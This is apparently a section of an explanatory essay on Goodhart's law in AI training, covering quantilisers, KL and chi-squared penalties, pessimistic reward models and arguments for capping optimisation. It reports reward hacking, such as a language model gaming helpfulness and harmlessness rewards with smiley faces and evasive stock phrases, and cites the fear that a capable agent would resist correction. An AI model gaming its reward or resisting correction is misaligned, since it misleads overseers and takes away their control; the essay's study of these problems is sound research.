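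Far fewer steps are certain to help when the proxy omits most of what matters. If true utility is the sum of *n* goods and the proxy is the sum of *k* of them, the cosine of the angle between the two is √(*k*/*n*). With 4 goods out of 100, the angle is 78°, and only steps within 12° of the proxy's direction are certain to help. To stay within this limit, designers need a rough idea of how much they have left out.

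Developers who can occasionally measure true quality can also use those measurements to decide how strongly to optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that, for the selection methods it covers, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If choosing the best of 16 answers gives better results than choosing from 4 or from 64, the best number must lie between 4 and 64. But the result also allows quality to fall first and then rise, in which case stopping at the first decline would be a mistake.

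### Choosing from the top one per cent

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser (2016) limits the search itself. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that people ordinarily take, and ranks the actions by their proxy scores. It then chooses at random from the best fraction *q*, in proportion to the base probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. An expected cost is the sum of each action's cost multiplied by its probability, so if costs are never negative,

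expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of ordinary actions

If ordinary actions do $2 of hidden damage on average, actions chosen with *q* = 0.01 do at most $200 on average. The designer doesn't need to know what the damage consists of, so the bound also covers omitted variables.

The quantiliser performs at its best in the example of the junction with 20 railway switches, where a single wrong rating among about a million led a maximiser to crash the trains. With *q* = 0.01 and equal base probabilities, the quantiliser crashes them about once in 10,500 choices. The true utility of its choices averages 0.895, compared with 0.9 for the best setting.

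A quantiliser does worse when bad actions are more common. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores under a flawed reward are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The table shows what a quantiliser would do in this case.

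| How the system chooses | Chance of the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top half (*q* = 0.5) | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top tenth (*q* = 0.1) | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top hundredth (*q* = 0.01) | 100% | 0.40 |
| Highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

At *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser is no safer than a maximiser, because the top 1% consists entirely of the worst answer. The bound still holds, but it is 100 × 2% = 200%, which rules nothing out. To choose *q*, a designer needs a rough idea of how often ordinary behaviour goes badly wrong.

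The factor of 1/*q* also limits the benefits. If ordinary researchers would propose a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 proposes it at most once in 10,000. The limit also has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that quantilises each of five successive steps separately with the same *q* can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it would be without quantilising. Cross and colleagues still recommend research on such designs, partly because these might be easier to redirect than a maximiser once people discover a mistake.

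### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Developers of language models already discourage unusual behaviour with the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with this penalty than without it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results fall further short of the ideal as the reward's errors grow and as the penalty weakens.

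Kwa and colleagues showed that the KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argued in 2025 for a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, *χ*², instead. This is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared change in probability divided by the original probability. It penalises making originally very rare outcomes more likely much more heavily than the KL penalty does. In Kwa and colleagues' example of a rare but enormous error, the KL divergence is about 0.0003, while *χ*² is about 100 million.

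A short argument shows why *χ*² is useful. Suppose the proxy and true utility have a positive correlation *r* under ordinary behaviour. In units of the proxy's standard deviation, the part of the proxy that is unrelated to true utility has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). A change in behaviour can raise the average of any variable by at most √*χ*² of its standard deviations. If the average proxy score rises by more than

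√(1 − *r*²) × √*χ*²

standard deviations, the unrelated part can't account for the whole rise, so average true utility must have risen too.

For a quantiliser, *χ*² is 1/*q* − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed, choosing from the top tenth is therefore certain to beat ordinary behaviour when the correlation *r* is above 0.81. The threshold rises to 0.96 for the top hundredth and 0.994 for the top thousandth. Weaker correlations may also be good enough, but this argument doesn't prove that they are. People can estimate *r* by judging a sample of ordinary outcomes, which is much easier than writing down true utility. The guarantee is of little use, though, if ordinary behaviour is already bad.

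A different approach builds the caution into the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unlike the original model's typical output, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* retrains the reward model itself to avoid overestimating answers, and reports that this makes the KL penalty unnecessary. This kind of caution can also rule out very good answers because they are unusual.

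### Should there be a general limit on optimisation?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers should limit how far they optimise any general-purpose AI. Data, computing power and model size are finite, so training never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures exactly what people want. Drawing on El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, they hold that the effect of further optimisation depends mainly on whether the resulting error has a heavier tail than true utility. Nobody can check whether it does, because nobody can write down true utility. They think the dangerous case, a heavier-tailed error, is a plausible default because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective leaves unconstrained. They fear that a capable agent would then resist correction, and that the loss of control would be irreversible.

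Because developers can't locate the breaking point beforehand, Maier and colleagues conclude that optimisation needs a limit. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the argument doesn't show where the limit should be. If developers don't know where the danger begins, any limit they set could stop optimisation too late or needlessly early. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks result guarantees that a helpful level of optimisation exists, but it doesn't show where that level is either. Restricting capacity can also backfire, depending on which model developers restrict. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, larger agents exploited flawed rewards more, but Gao and colleagues found that quality fell less with larger reward models.

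The claim about tails is also uncertain. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both seemed to have light tails. Light-tailed errors can still do harm, however, if they tend to occur when true utility is low.

People can also judge results without being able to write down what they value, so developers can increase optimisation in stages and ask people to rate the output at each one. The predictions of Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-*n* sampling held well beyond the sample sizes they based it on, although a large reward model rated the outputs instead of people. Such predictions can't help if the first serious failure is irreversible or takes years to appear. Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest in those cases. It favours limits like the quantiliser's, whose bound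 on harm doesn't depend on the point where further optimisation becomes harmful.

### Many possible values, with diminishing returns

Armstrong has also argued that a maximiser can avoid extremes if it is uncertain which of many values people hold, and if each value has diminishing returns. Suppose a maximiser has 10 units to divide between *x* and *y*, and thinks that people value only one of them, more likely *x*. The table shows how much it gives to *y* when it maximises expected utility.

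| Chance that people value *y* | Utility is proportional to the amount | Utility is its square root | Utility is its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't protect *y*, because with constant returns the optimiser spends its whole budget on the likelier value. Mildly diminishing returns protect *y* only when the two values are almost equally likely. With logarithmic returns, each value's share of the budget equals its probability, and more power improves the outcome. If the budget grows from 10 to 1,000 units, a value with a 1% chance of being right receives 10 units, as much as the whole original budget.

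*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) studied a language model trained with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. When training added the two rewards together, the model inflated its harmlessness score with evasive statements and its helpfulness score with smiley faces and stock phrases. The researchers then reshaped each reward so that improvements counted more at low scores than at high ones, and reported better answers.

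That experiment protected two qualities that the designers already measured. A value that isn't among the optimiser's candidates has a probability of zero, so it gets nothing even with a logarithm. A longer list of candidates omits fewer values, but the designer must still decide how likely each one is and how quickly its returns diminish. In the table, the choice of how quickly returns diminish alone changes the share of a value with a 1% chance by a factor of about a hundred.
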